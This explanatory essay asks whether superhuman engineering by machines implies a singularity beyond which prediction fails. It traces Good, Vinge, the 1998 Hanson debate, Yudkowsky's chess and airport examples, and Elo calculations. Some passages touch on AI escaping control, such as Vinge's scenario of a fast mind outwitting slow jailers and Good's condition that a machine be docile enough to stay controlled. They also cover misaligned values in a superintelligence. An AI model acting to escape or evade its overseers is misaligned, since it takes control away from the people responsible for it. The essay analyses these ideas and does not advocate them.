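# Does automating engineering bring a point beyond which predictions fail?

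## Two claims that share the word "singularity"

A technological singularity is a supposed break in human history caused by technology. The term covers several ideas, and people often treat two of them as one. The first is a prediction horizon, a point in time beyond which nobody can usefully foresee events. The second is superhuman engineering, meaning machines that produce designs that meet stated requirements better, faster or more cheaply than the best human engineers can. A person could believe either without the other. Most of the writers who gave the word its present use touched on both, though, so it takes some care to tell who claimed what.

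### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The earliest well-known use of "singularity" for human history is secondhand. It comes from *John von Neumann* (1958), a memorial essay by Stanislaw Ulam about his friend, a mathematician and founder of game theory and of computing who died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

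Ulam paraphrased this idea, right after quoting von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose interest in science. So nobody knows how von Neumann phrased it or how seriously he meant it. The paraphrase is also about what can continue, not whether anyone could foresee what comes next. A page later, Ulam described von Neumann as a keen forecaster who extended his huge knowledge of history into the future by "a sort of analytic continuation" (the mathematical term for extending a function past the region where it was first defined). According to Ulam, most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War, and about its military course, were amazingly good. After the war, von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely to happen almost at once.

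The engineering claim came from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the result would be what Good named an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later quoted this argument at length.

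Good defined his machine as better than people at everything intellectual, so it is close to true by definition that it would design machines better than people can. The definition doesn't settle whether each generation's gain would be big enough to keep the process going, which has to be studied with growth models. It also didn't help Good predict when such a machine would be built. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

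He did touch on prediction. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He also expected the intelligence explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). These remarks only partly describe a prediction horizon, because he had no doubt that the machines would be better and would leave human intelligence far behind.

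Vinge joined the two ideas. He wrote in *Omni* magazine in January 1983 that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, entry *Singularity*). Ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium, he set out the idea in full in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993). He distinguished it from von Neumann's, which seemed to him to concern ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and argued that what follows is unknowable because of the gap between such minds and ours. In a 2001 interview he credited von Neumann, too, with saying that the situation would become unknowable, which goes further than Ulam's sentence does.

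In his 1993 essay, Vinge also asked what people would see if the singularity were never going to happen. He answered that gains in computer hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody had managed to automate the design work needed for further improvement. The world would have some very powerful hardware but no runaway improvement. So on his account, machines have to take over much of engineering before predictions fail. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

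### What the word meant in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The function 1/*x* has a singularity at zero, where it has no value, and it grows without limit as *x* shrinks towards zero from above. Ulam's essay uses the phrase "*essential* singularity", which refers to a kind found in functions of complex numbers. In any neighbourhood of such a point, however small, the function comes as close as you like to every complex number, so it neither settles towards one value nor tends to infinity as it nears the point.

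A mathematician who has the formula for a function can say exactly where its singularity lies and what the function does on either side of it. For example, 1/*x* has a singularity at zero, but it is as well behaved for negative numbers as for positive ones. A mathematical singularity therefore doesn't make what lies beyond it unknowable, although the image does suggest unpredictability and perhaps von Neumann meant it that way.

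Physics has two relevant ideas that are easy to confuse. General relativity implies that the curvature of space-time grows without limit inside a black hole, and there the equations stop giving answers. Physicists also call that a singularity. An event horizon is the boundary around the black hole from inside which no light or other signal can get out. The equations still work at the horizon, and a traveller who fell through the horizon of a big enough black hole would notice nothing special. The horizon limits the information that reaches people who stay outside.

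In 1983, Vinge compared the singularity to the centre of a black hole, where theory fails. In slides for a talk to computing professionals, Vinge (2005) said he had borrowed from mathematics the idea of a place where the rules profoundly change, and noted that nothing need become infinite. From physics he took the idea that what follows is "intrinsically less knowable" than earlier technological advances were. He had also made a much stronger claim in a remark to the writer Kevin Kelly, reproduced by Elon University, where he explained the name by saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

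The claim that the next advance will be harder to foresee than the last few is modest, and it may have been true of several past periods. A prediction horizon in the full sense requires the stronger claim.

### Three schools, or nine meanings

By 2007, "singularity" had acquired so many senses that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found it annoying. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the senses into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim.

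He associated accelerating change mainly with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people who expect about as much change as they have already seen will expect too little. The strong version adds that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date future inventions with fair precision.

The core claim of Vinge's event horizon school is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and that the future will then differ in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as you would have to play chess as well as IBM's Deep Blue to know where it will move. On this view, the future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable.

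Yudkowsky placed himself, along with Good, in the intelligence explosion school, which holds that because minds make technology, technology that makes better minds creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

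The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky pointed out. Quicker technology would bring smarter minds sooner, and smarter minds would speed up technology. The strong claims conflict. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict something about 2099. This contradicts both the strong event horizon claim, that nobody can see past that arrival, and the strong intelligence explosion claim, that progress would by then be far above the old curve. The last two claims arguably conflict with each other as well, because a chain reaction running up to superintelligence is itself a prediction about what happens after smarter minds appear. A steep, smooth curve, taken at full strength, helps people predict the future, so it is a poor argument for a prediction horizon.

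Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the word. Three are accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon. Another five are technology that speeds up its own development, the mere emergence of superintelligence, a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis of growing complexity, and the inflexion point at which growth begins to slow. The ninth is progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, which few if any people find plausible. Sandberg also complained that the word is misleading, because some people take it in the mathematical sense and ignore the idea as unphysical.

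Of the nine meanings, only the prediction horizon is directly about what people can foresee. The inflexion point is nearly the opposite, since change slows after it. Sandberg remarked that many writers combine several of the meanings, and he gave Vinge's 1993 essay as an example. The things they describe may happen together, but they don't imply one another.

### What counts as engineering

To test whether machines have become superhuman engineers, we need to define engineering as tasks that a machine could pass or fail. Engineering starts with a specification, which lists the requirements. For example, a bracket for an aircraft seat must weigh less than 200 grams, hold a certain load and last for a certain number of flights. A designer produces a candidate, and a verifier checks whether it meets the specification. The verifier can be a simulation, a test, a measurement or a proof check.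 Often the candidate fails, and the designer tries again. Finally, a factory has to make thousands of copies at a price somebody will pay.

A machine might beat every human at designing a bracket and still be no help in writing the requirements or running the factory. Vinge drew a similar distinction in 2005, when he sorted software into three kinds. The first is programs that people can prove correct, which he expected to remain few and tightly constrained. The second is projects open to an engineering approach, whose builders can at least pretend to themselves that they have a "well-defined product specification". He called everything else "Mongo Projects", very large things that customers badly want but can describe only vaguely, though they feel sure they will recognize success when they see it. A claim of superhuman engineering is easiest to check where the specification is tight, whereas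 for a Mongo Project it is hard even to say what would count as outperforming humans.

Writing a specification means stating in advance what the finished object will do, and the object passes only if it does that. An excellent engineer, human or machine, therefore produces predictable results in the respects the specification covers. The uncertainty lies in whatever the specification left out, such as the uses people find for the object.

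### Four everyday cases

Two claims are logically independent if each could be true or false whether or not the other is true. An example of each of the four combinations is enough to show this, and all four occur in everyday life.

| | People can foresee it | People cannot foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| **A superhuman problem-solver is at work** | A top chess engine will beat the world champion | Which move the engine will play on turn 30 |
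| **No superhuman problem-solver is at work** | The time of tomorrow's high tide | Whether it will rain on a given afternoon next month |

Everyone knows how the match will end because the engine is far better at chess than any person. The rain involves no intelligence, yet forecasters cannot predict it beyond general odds for the season. Both chess cases concern the same engine in the same game, which suggests that predictability should be judged one event at a time.

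This result is limited because chess, unlike history, has fixed rules and a final score. Superhuman engineering might in practice make the future much harder to foresee, for example by producing far more new inventions each year. The four cases show only that "nobody can know what comes next" does not follow directly from "machines will out-design us".

### Announcements that it has arrived

Technology leaders have lately begun to say that the singularity is under way. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened his blog essay *The Gentle Singularity* with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). Taken literally, the physicists' image would rule out forecasts of what lies ahead, but Altman went on to make several. He wrote that systems that can figure out novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, that robots that can do tasks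 in the real world might follow in 2027, and that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He found it hard even to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035, but he also called progress "one smooth curve" and wrote that most of the path ahead "is now lit".

Altman thought a feedback loop had begun in which existing AI tools were helping researchers build better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". This is an early stage of what Good's argument describes, but Altman used the name for Vinge's argument. Fortune (2025) likewise explained the event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

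Altman went further in July 2026, telling a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) explained the term as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. A day later, *What is the AI singularity* (Khaleej Times, 2026) explained the same remark differently, as progress beyond people's ability to reliably predict or control it. Altman's other comments on the podcast fit the ABC version better. According to *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* (The Indian Express), he described an exponential curve with no single tipping point, though he thought the curve could now "go one way or another".

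On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said "The singularity is here" in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*). He too had in mind a loop in which AI helps researchers make discoveries and the discoveries make better AI possible. *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (Report, 2026), a news agency article relaying Reuters, gives the word another sense, AI development that outpaces human control. According to that article, Clark expected the speed-up to feel "confusing and disorienting", which is about the closest he came to describing a prediction horizon. He also cited one of Anthropic's internal models, which under certain conditions projected US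 output of $44 trillion in 2030, up from a little over $30 trillion. Clark granted that this sounded outlandish, and the projection depends on the technology continuing to improve. Even so, he was offering a forecast for four years after he said the singularity had arrived.

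## Vinge's case for an unknowable future, and the objections of 1998

Vinge's 1993 essay makes the classic case for a prediction horizon, which he argues would follow from machines that think and design better than people. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked a group of critics to examine the essay. Until then, most of the doubters Vinge met had questioned whether anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person. Vinge noticed that these critics more often questioned his claim that the world after such machines would be unknowable.

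### The argument of 1993

Vinge began with four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. A computer might "wake up", or a large network might do so together with its users. People might become so closely joined to their computers that the pair counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend on computer hardware, which had improved along a steady curve for decades. Vinge extended that curve and predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, 2005 to 2030. In notes he added in 2003, he still thought the range reasonable.

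Vinge next argued that progress would speed up once greater-than-human intelligence drove it. Natural selection tests a design by letting the animal live or die. People can test ideas in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave the human past as far behind as people have left the other animals. They could also create still more intelligent machines, as Good had argued, and do so faster each time. Vinge thought that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within a century.

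From this Vinge concluded that there is a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He first cited the experience of writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do. They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years in the future. Now they felt an "opaque wall" across the near future, and even stories about interplanetary empires seemed to lie behind it.

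Most of this argument is about speed, and speed alone doesn't make anything unknowable. If people have no idea what the world will be like in a million years, and progress becomes fast enough to produce that world by 2050, they will have just as little idea about 2050. But anything they do know about the distant future, such as what the laws of physics forbid, will also apply to 2050.

The difficulties of science-fiction writers are also weak evidence that the future is unknowable. A novelist needs particular people and inventions, and may be unable to imagine them even when a forecaster could still predict general trends. In the email debate that followed the 1998 comments, of which a selection of fifteen posts survives (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Damien Sullivan imagined human beings dissolving into an inhuman soup of thinking abilities. He wrote that no novelist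 could tell stories about that, even if an economist saw "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP". According to Vinge, science-fiction writers had by 2003 developed various tricks for denying that superhuman machines were possible or for keeping them out of the plot.

### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge had a better argument, which depends on what kind of superhuman mind appears. He called a mind that only thinks faster than a human "weak superhumanity". To show how much speed alone could do, he asked readers to imagine being imprisoned at home by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than they did. A year of thinking for the prisoner would last about half a minute for the jailers. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out after some years of planning.

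Strong superhumanity means a different kind of mind. Vinge suggested that running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand dog-years still wouldn't produce any human insight. He thought the difference between people and strongly superhuman minds would be just as profound, though he found it hard to say what such minds would be like. He wondered what would happen when minds could copy and merge pieces of themselves, or when a self could grow and shrink. He believed the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, but that many people's speculations assumed weak superhumanity.

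The weak kind would be enough for the engineering claim. A machine that thought like a good human engineer, but finished a year's work in half a minute, would beat every engineering firm on speed and probably on cost. Its designs would still be the kind that people make, and an ordinary engineer could understand them afterwards. In the 1998 emails, Vinge said something similar about uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer. In its most conservative form, he wrote, uploading would only make people faster. They would not become much greater "within themselves", although outsiders would see a form of superhumanity.

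So machines could take over engineering without ever becoming the sort of mind that Vinge's better argument depends on. They might still change the world too quickly for anyone to keep up, but that is again a problem of speed.

### What happens if nobody can automate design

Vinge thought no singularity would come unless machines took over design work. He drew on a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992, where participants disagreed about how much computing a brain does. A minority thought the biggest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would catch up in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case computers might be short by a factor of ten billion.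 If this last group was right, Vinge wrote, hardware would level off too early and there might never be a singularity.

Ten years later, Vinge thought that he had left out the strongest argument against a singularity. People might get all the hardware they needed and still be unable to organise it into anything superhuman, because large software projects would keep failing. He gave this possibility a half-joking name, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this rule, the best possible effectiveness of a software system grows in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware:

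*E* = *k* log₂ *H*

Here *E* is the effectiveness of the software, *H* that of the hardware, and *k* a constant. Each doubling of *H* adds *k* to *E*. If hardware doubles every two years, it becomes about a thousand times more powerful in twenty years, while the software's effectiveness rises by only 10*k*. A system that started at 30*k* would be a third better. Vinge had first proposed the rule in 1998, when he admitted that he wasn't claiming it was true and hadn't given "effectiveness" any numerical meaning.

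The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of Hanson's critics, agreed with him that design is the bottleneck. Bostrom considered a world with mature nanotechnology, meaning machines that can build almost anything molecule by molecule, but without superintelligence. He expected very fast progress there by the standards of the day, but not a singularity, because designing complex machines and medical instruments for nanotechnology to build would be a huge task. Vinge accepted this and thought progress in such a world would level off.

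None of this means that automating design is enough to bring about a point beyond which predictions fail. Vinge observed in 1993 that mathematics software and computer-aided design already spared people most low-level drudgery, but he considered this only an early symptom of the approach to such a point.

### What Bostrom and Nielsen thought people could foresee

Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, explained that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one idea for long. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and thirteen did. Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group. More and Vita-More (2013), in *The Transhumanist Reader*, reprinted the debate with contributions by eight of the thirteen.

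Bostrom separated three ideas that were all called the singularity. Verticality means that technological progress becomes so fast that its curve is nearly vertical. Superintelligence means that minds smarter than human ones exist. Unpredictability means that people cannot know beforehand what the world will be like afterwards. Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third failed, Vinge would say that there had been no singularity or that he had been wrong about its nature.

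Bostrom thought this could well happen. He pointed out that unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it rules out any knowledge of the later world, however hard people try to get it. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they couldn't anticipate the results of their efforts. That consequence is awkward but doesn't make the claim false, so to disprove it Bostrom needed examples of things people could predict.

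Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent superintelligences competed, he expected economic reasoning to predict some of their behavior. His most ambitious prediction concerned values. People would create the first superintelligence, so they should be able to influence its values, and its advanced technology would let it shape the world to fit them. A forecaster could therefore list the values that the most influential people were likely to hold at the time and work out which end state each would lead to. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, because once events were on the track to one of these end states, they would continue until they reached it.

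To predict the future using the track hypothesis, a forecaster has to know who the makers will be, and the makers have to succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. Bostrom granted that a serious mistake could leave it with other values. Even if both conditions were met, he admitted, it might be hard to calculate what arrangement of matter would best serve a given value, or to imagine what living in such a world would feel like. Nobody has been able to check any of these predictions, but they show that people can reason about a world with superintelligence in it by starting from things they can study beforehand, such as what the makers want.

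Bostrom still held this view in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009). He conceded that technological and social predictions are notoriously unreliable, but called it misguided to give up on prediction altogether.

The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable, and argued that predicting something only requires giving some possible futures a higher probability than others. Before the American election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people had good reason to think it very likely. By this standard, people can say useful things about a world run by superhuman machines even if they can only rule out some possibilities.

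Physics already rules out some technologies. Relativity gives strong reasons to believe that no machine will ever send a signal faster than light. In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies an unknown quantum state, and their proofs used only facts physicists had known since the 1920s. So people can learn about the limits of future technology without knowing what that technology will be. Nielsen admitted that such limits are arguably not the most interesting things to know, and he was "not sure" whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions.

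### Goldfish and insects

Hanson objected to a comparison he attributed to Vinge, that people would understand posthumans (the superhuman minds that come after us) about as well as goldfish understand people. He argued that this assumes minds can be ranked on a single scale, with each one baffling to those well below it. He thought the important difference was between minds that can handle abstract ideas and minds that cannot. Human language can express a very wide range of claims, and a general-purpose computer can eventually work out a huge range of results. A goldfish fails to understand us because it seems to have no abstract understanding at all. People can think abstractly and know a good deal of science about how minds work, so they should be able to understand many minds more capable than their own. Groups already manage systems that no single member fully understands, so a group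 could understand a mind too complex for one person.

Hanson granted that new kinds of minds might make the future somewhat harder to see. But he saw "no sharp horizon", only a view that fades into a fog of possibilities, as it always has. (He also doubted Vinge's timetable, partly because improvements get harder once people have made the easy ones.)

His argument works better against the claim that posthuman minds would be incomprehensible than against the claim that they would be unpredictable. Someone might follow every step of a posthuman's explanation and still have been unable to guess it in advance. Nielsen remarked in his own comment that understanding something doesn't necessarily make it predictable.

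In the posts he and colleagues wrote, the programmer Hal Finney argued that it is also possible to predict something without understanding it. He used a version of the goldfish comparison in which insects stand for people and people stand for posthumans. Insects probably understand nothing, but evolution has built a rough model of the world into their behaviour. In Finney's view, that model copes reasonably well with human beings, at the level of detail that matters to an insect. Butterflies are right to avoid us as they do other large animals, since some people do try to catch them. Lice and cockroaches have long thrived in human company. Finney thought people might likewise draw some simple conclusions about posthumans without coming close to understanding them.

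This is less reassuring than it may seem, because insects got their useful instincts through the deaths of less suited insects over countless generations. People meeting superhuman minds for the first time would have no such history, and they would care about much more than survival.

Anders Sandberg, in a complaint that two of the other critics quoted, said that many discussions close with the remark that we cannot predict anything about the world after the singularity. He said this ends all further inquiry, just as "It is the Will of God" does for religious believers, and leaves many people feeling helpless. Bostrom and Hanson both called the claim a mental block. The claim could have these bad effects even if it were true. But anyone who accepts it too early will stop looking for evidence that might refute it, which is a good reason to ask for strong arguments first.

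### Vinge's reply

Vinge summarized his position in two claims. The first was that the creation of superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for another few years. The second was that this intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second claim is weaker than "unknowable", because people could still partly understand progress that is less understandable than before.

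Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, but his intuition still favoured the stronger claim. Over the previous five or ten years, though, he had come to find a view like Hanson's more and more plausible. He described a superhuman mind whose self-aware part was no deeper than a person's, but which drew on an enormous amount of mental work below awareness. It would be rather like a human with extraordinarily good intuition, and he found this situation "fairly imaginable".

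He also denied that anything would become infinite, as he would again in 2005, and agreed with another critic, Peter McCluskey, that the word "singularity" wrongly suggests it. He liked the word because in physics and mathematical modelling it marks a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. This is a much weaker claim than that the future lies behind an opaque wall. If a more complicated description would work, forecasting would be hard, but nothing he said shows that it must fail.

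Vinge replied to Nielsen that he had once said, perhaps through a character in a story, that after the singularity people might attain any "Human-statable goal whose success can be objectively measured". The next line was a question about what the humans would do after that. He conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals nobody could ever attain, but still expected extreme successes.

His remark is a prediction about what happens beyond the supposed horizon, and it covers the tasks that count as engineering here, because a goal that people can state is a specification and an objective measurement of success is a verifier. So even at his most speculative, Vinge expected people to be able to foresee that superhuman engineering would deliver what they asked for. He didn't offer the same assurance about what they would want next, or about goals they cannot put into words.

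### The version that survives

The claim that people can know nothing about the world after superhuman intelligence fails. One reliable prediction is enough to refute it, and a very good candidate is that signals still won't travel faster than light. Vinge didn't act as though he believed the claim. He told Hanson that he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that if the change came slowly it was "a matter of life and death that we do so".

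After these objections, Vinge's claim is one of degree, and it is stronger for some subjects than for others. People have fairly good reasons to expect that superhuman machines would obey physics and succeed at many tasks with measurable goals. They have much less basis for predicting institutions, or what it would be like to live among such minds. These may well become harder to foresee than they were in the past, as Vinge believed. But his evidence consisted of analogies with animals and his own intuition, and it is hard to see how anyone could test the claim without a way to measure how understandable an advance is, which he did not give.

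The horizon also depends on the observer. Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen, thought the singularity had already arrived for most people, since they had no useful model of the technological changes around them. In the emails, Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. He still preferred the word "singularity" because he expected a change about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and because he wasn't sure that someone who went through it would still be the same person.

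After reading Vinge's replies, Hanson wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", and that timing was now the central issue. Most thoughtful people would accept that a billion years of further technology could produce superhuman machines and a world that is very hard for us to envision. The radical claim was that this would take a few decades, and then a few years more. Hanson wanted an analysis to support that timetable and felt he never got one. On 16 September he gave up, writing "Uncle", having decided that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That is a little unfair, since Vinge had also said that the changes would be harder to understand than earlier ones. But few people would dispute what remains of Vinge's claim without the timetable.

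### Symptoms to watch for

Vinge preferred to treat the singularity as one of several scenarios and to look for signs of which one was coming. In September 1998 he called betting foolish but volunteered that his first bet would be on a very rapid takeoff. His second was that there would be no singularity, because people would never learn to manage complex software.

To tell these apart, Vinge suggested watching how people build their largest systems. If they kept treating the work as "software engineering", with methods that fix in advance what each part will do, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable, biological methods to get the performance they wanted, he thought a singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. He thought people would trust such systems with their lives, as they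 have trusted dogs, because the systems would probably be more reliable for very large and complex jobs. Today's AI systems, which developers train on data instead of programming rule by rule, fit Vinge's description fairly well.

He named two other symptoms in 1998. The most effective research organisations would no longer have crippling shortages of scientists and engineers, and people would begin to see lasting technological unemployment rather than jobs moving between sectors. In 1993 he had also expected automation to replace increasingly high-level jobs and ideas to spread ever faster.

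Nearly all of these are signs that machines are taking over skilled work, including engineering. Someone could observe all of them and learn very little about whether forecasts were getting worse. Vinge came closest to describing a sign of failing foresight in the 1993 essay, where he expected the trouble science-fiction writers were having to spread to other creative work. His example was comic-book writers, who worried about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything a reader might see.

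## Why a better problem-solver's steps are hard to foresee and its results often are not

Vinge supported his claim with analogies between people and animals. The chess comparison that Yudkowsky attributed to the event horizon school is a tighter argument. Anyone who could always predict a stronger player's next move could play that move, and would then be as strong. So nobody can reliably predict the moves of a better player, and on this view nobody can foresee what superhuman machines will bring about either.

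Yudkowsky accepted the argument about moves but rejected that conclusion. The chess argument is only about predicting which steps a problem-solver will take (action prediction), not what those steps will achieve (outcome prediction).

### Predicting every move

This argument is now called Vinge's principle. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI theory, limits it to domains too complicated for perfect play. Tic-tac-toe is too simple, because most people learn as children how to force a draw. Chess is also simple in theory. Plus' *Practice makes perfect* explains that it is finite, involves no chance and hides nothing from either player, so perfect players could foresee the whole game through to checkmate. People can't predict a strong engine's moves because the calculation is far too long for them.

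The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, therefore had to give up the ability to foresee its moves, at least "without machine aid", as Arbital puts it. A reader of the entry objected that somebody could work through the whole program by hand on paper and get every move right. This would take an absurdly long time, but the objection is sound and narrows the principle. Someone who runs the program, on paper or on a second computer, can predict Deep Blue's moves without getting any better at chess. They can't predict those moves using only their own understanding of the game.

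The argument also applies only to someone who can predict nearly every move. Some moves are easy to guess (if one player takes a queen, the other usually takes back), and a club player might guess many of a grandmaster's moves and still lose because of the moves they missed.

### Kasparov, Mr. G and the drive to the airport

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asked what he believed when he believed that Kasparov was a better chess player than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. He was too weak a player to tell their moves apart. To guess either player's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. He answered that he expected their game to end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov. A draw or a win for Mr. G would prove that expectation wrong.

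He also imagined a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. At each junction he has no idea which way the car will turn, but he is confident it will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of town. He needs to know only that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and can plan a route.

Yudkowsky's knowledge of his friend lets him predict the destination but none of the turns. Most forecasts give the intermediate steps as well as the result. To find out where the planets will be in a hundred years, an astronomer starts with where they are now and calculates forwards. Some problems have a shortcut. If a coin starts on heads and is turned over once a minute, we can tell that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without following each change. But the same shortcut also gives the answer for every minute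 in between.

One commenter on the essay saw nothing strange in this. A thermostat set to 20°C will keep a room near that temperature, though nobody can say exactly when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The temperature is predictable because the heating comes on whenever the room gets too cold, whatever the cause. The commenter thought Kasparov and the driver were further examples. If so, predicting outcomes doesn't depend on anything mysterious about minds, which strengthens Yudkowsky's reply to Vinge.

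Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of knowledge. As a program becomes more capable, people become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the final outcome.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Another commenter pointed out that a pinball's path is unpredictable but it still ends up in the hole at the bottom, and asked whether that made gravity a genius. One reply was that if you knew the odds for every bounce, you could work out that the ball would reach the bottom. Knowing the odds for each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict that he will win, because you also need to know that he is trying to.

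Arbital's contributors make this point with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every legal move. Your probabilities can be well calibrated, meaning that moves you give a 5% chance turn up about 5% of the time, even if you know very little. With 20 legal moves, you could give each one 5%. RandomBlue picks each move at random, using your probabilities. In any given position, you have exactly the same expectations about both players' moves, but you expect to do far worse against Deep Blue.

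Now suppose your opponent leaves a rook undefended, a move you had given a 1% chance. If you are playing RandomBlue, it has randomly picked a move that you rightly thought was bad, so you take the rook and expect to win sooner. If you are playing Deep Blue, it has rated this move above all the others, including the ones you thought were better. It has probably found something you missed, so you should expect to lose sooner.

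You can have these different expectations only because you can't work out everything that follows from what you know. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, explains that the standard theory of rational choice assumes an agent who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. For such an agent, knowing that a player will act rationally is the same as knowing which moves the player will make. The theory therefore can't describe trusting someone cleverer than you. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, studied a hard version of the problem, in which a machine has to reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. According to *Embedded Agency*, the results up to 2019 covered only limited kinds of decision-maker, such as those that settle for a good enough outcome. Good examples support Yudkowsky's reply,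 but it lacks a complete mathematical theory.

Kasparov faced something like RandomBlue in real life. He won the first game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue, but the machine's 44th move puzzled him, and he put it down to "superior intelligence", according to *Man vs Machine*, a page on his website. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, told the radio producer Stephanie Foo that a bug had made the program play a random move (Foo, 2014, *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*). In the second game, Kasparov resigned in a position he could have drawn. Campbell's theory is that Kasparov overestimated the machine and assumed it would never make a mistake that allowed a draw.

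Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov thought the idea that the bug had affected him was ridiculous. Greengard blamed a very strong move the computer played in the second game, when Kasparov had set a trap that computers usually fell for. But he agreed that Kasparov then gave the computer the benefit of the doubt and missed the draw. On both accounts, Kasparov lost half a point by trusting the machine's skill too much. A strong player's surprising move is bad news for the opponent only if the move isn't a blunder.

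### The same example with numbers

Chess players measure their strength by Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a gap of 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, so *E* is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

The usual unit for uncertainty is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Someone who spreads their guess evenly over 30 legal moves has log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, of uncertainty about the next move. If we treat the result as either a win or a loss, with a 0.99 chance of a win, the uncertainty is

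−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Uncertainty about the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 bits |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

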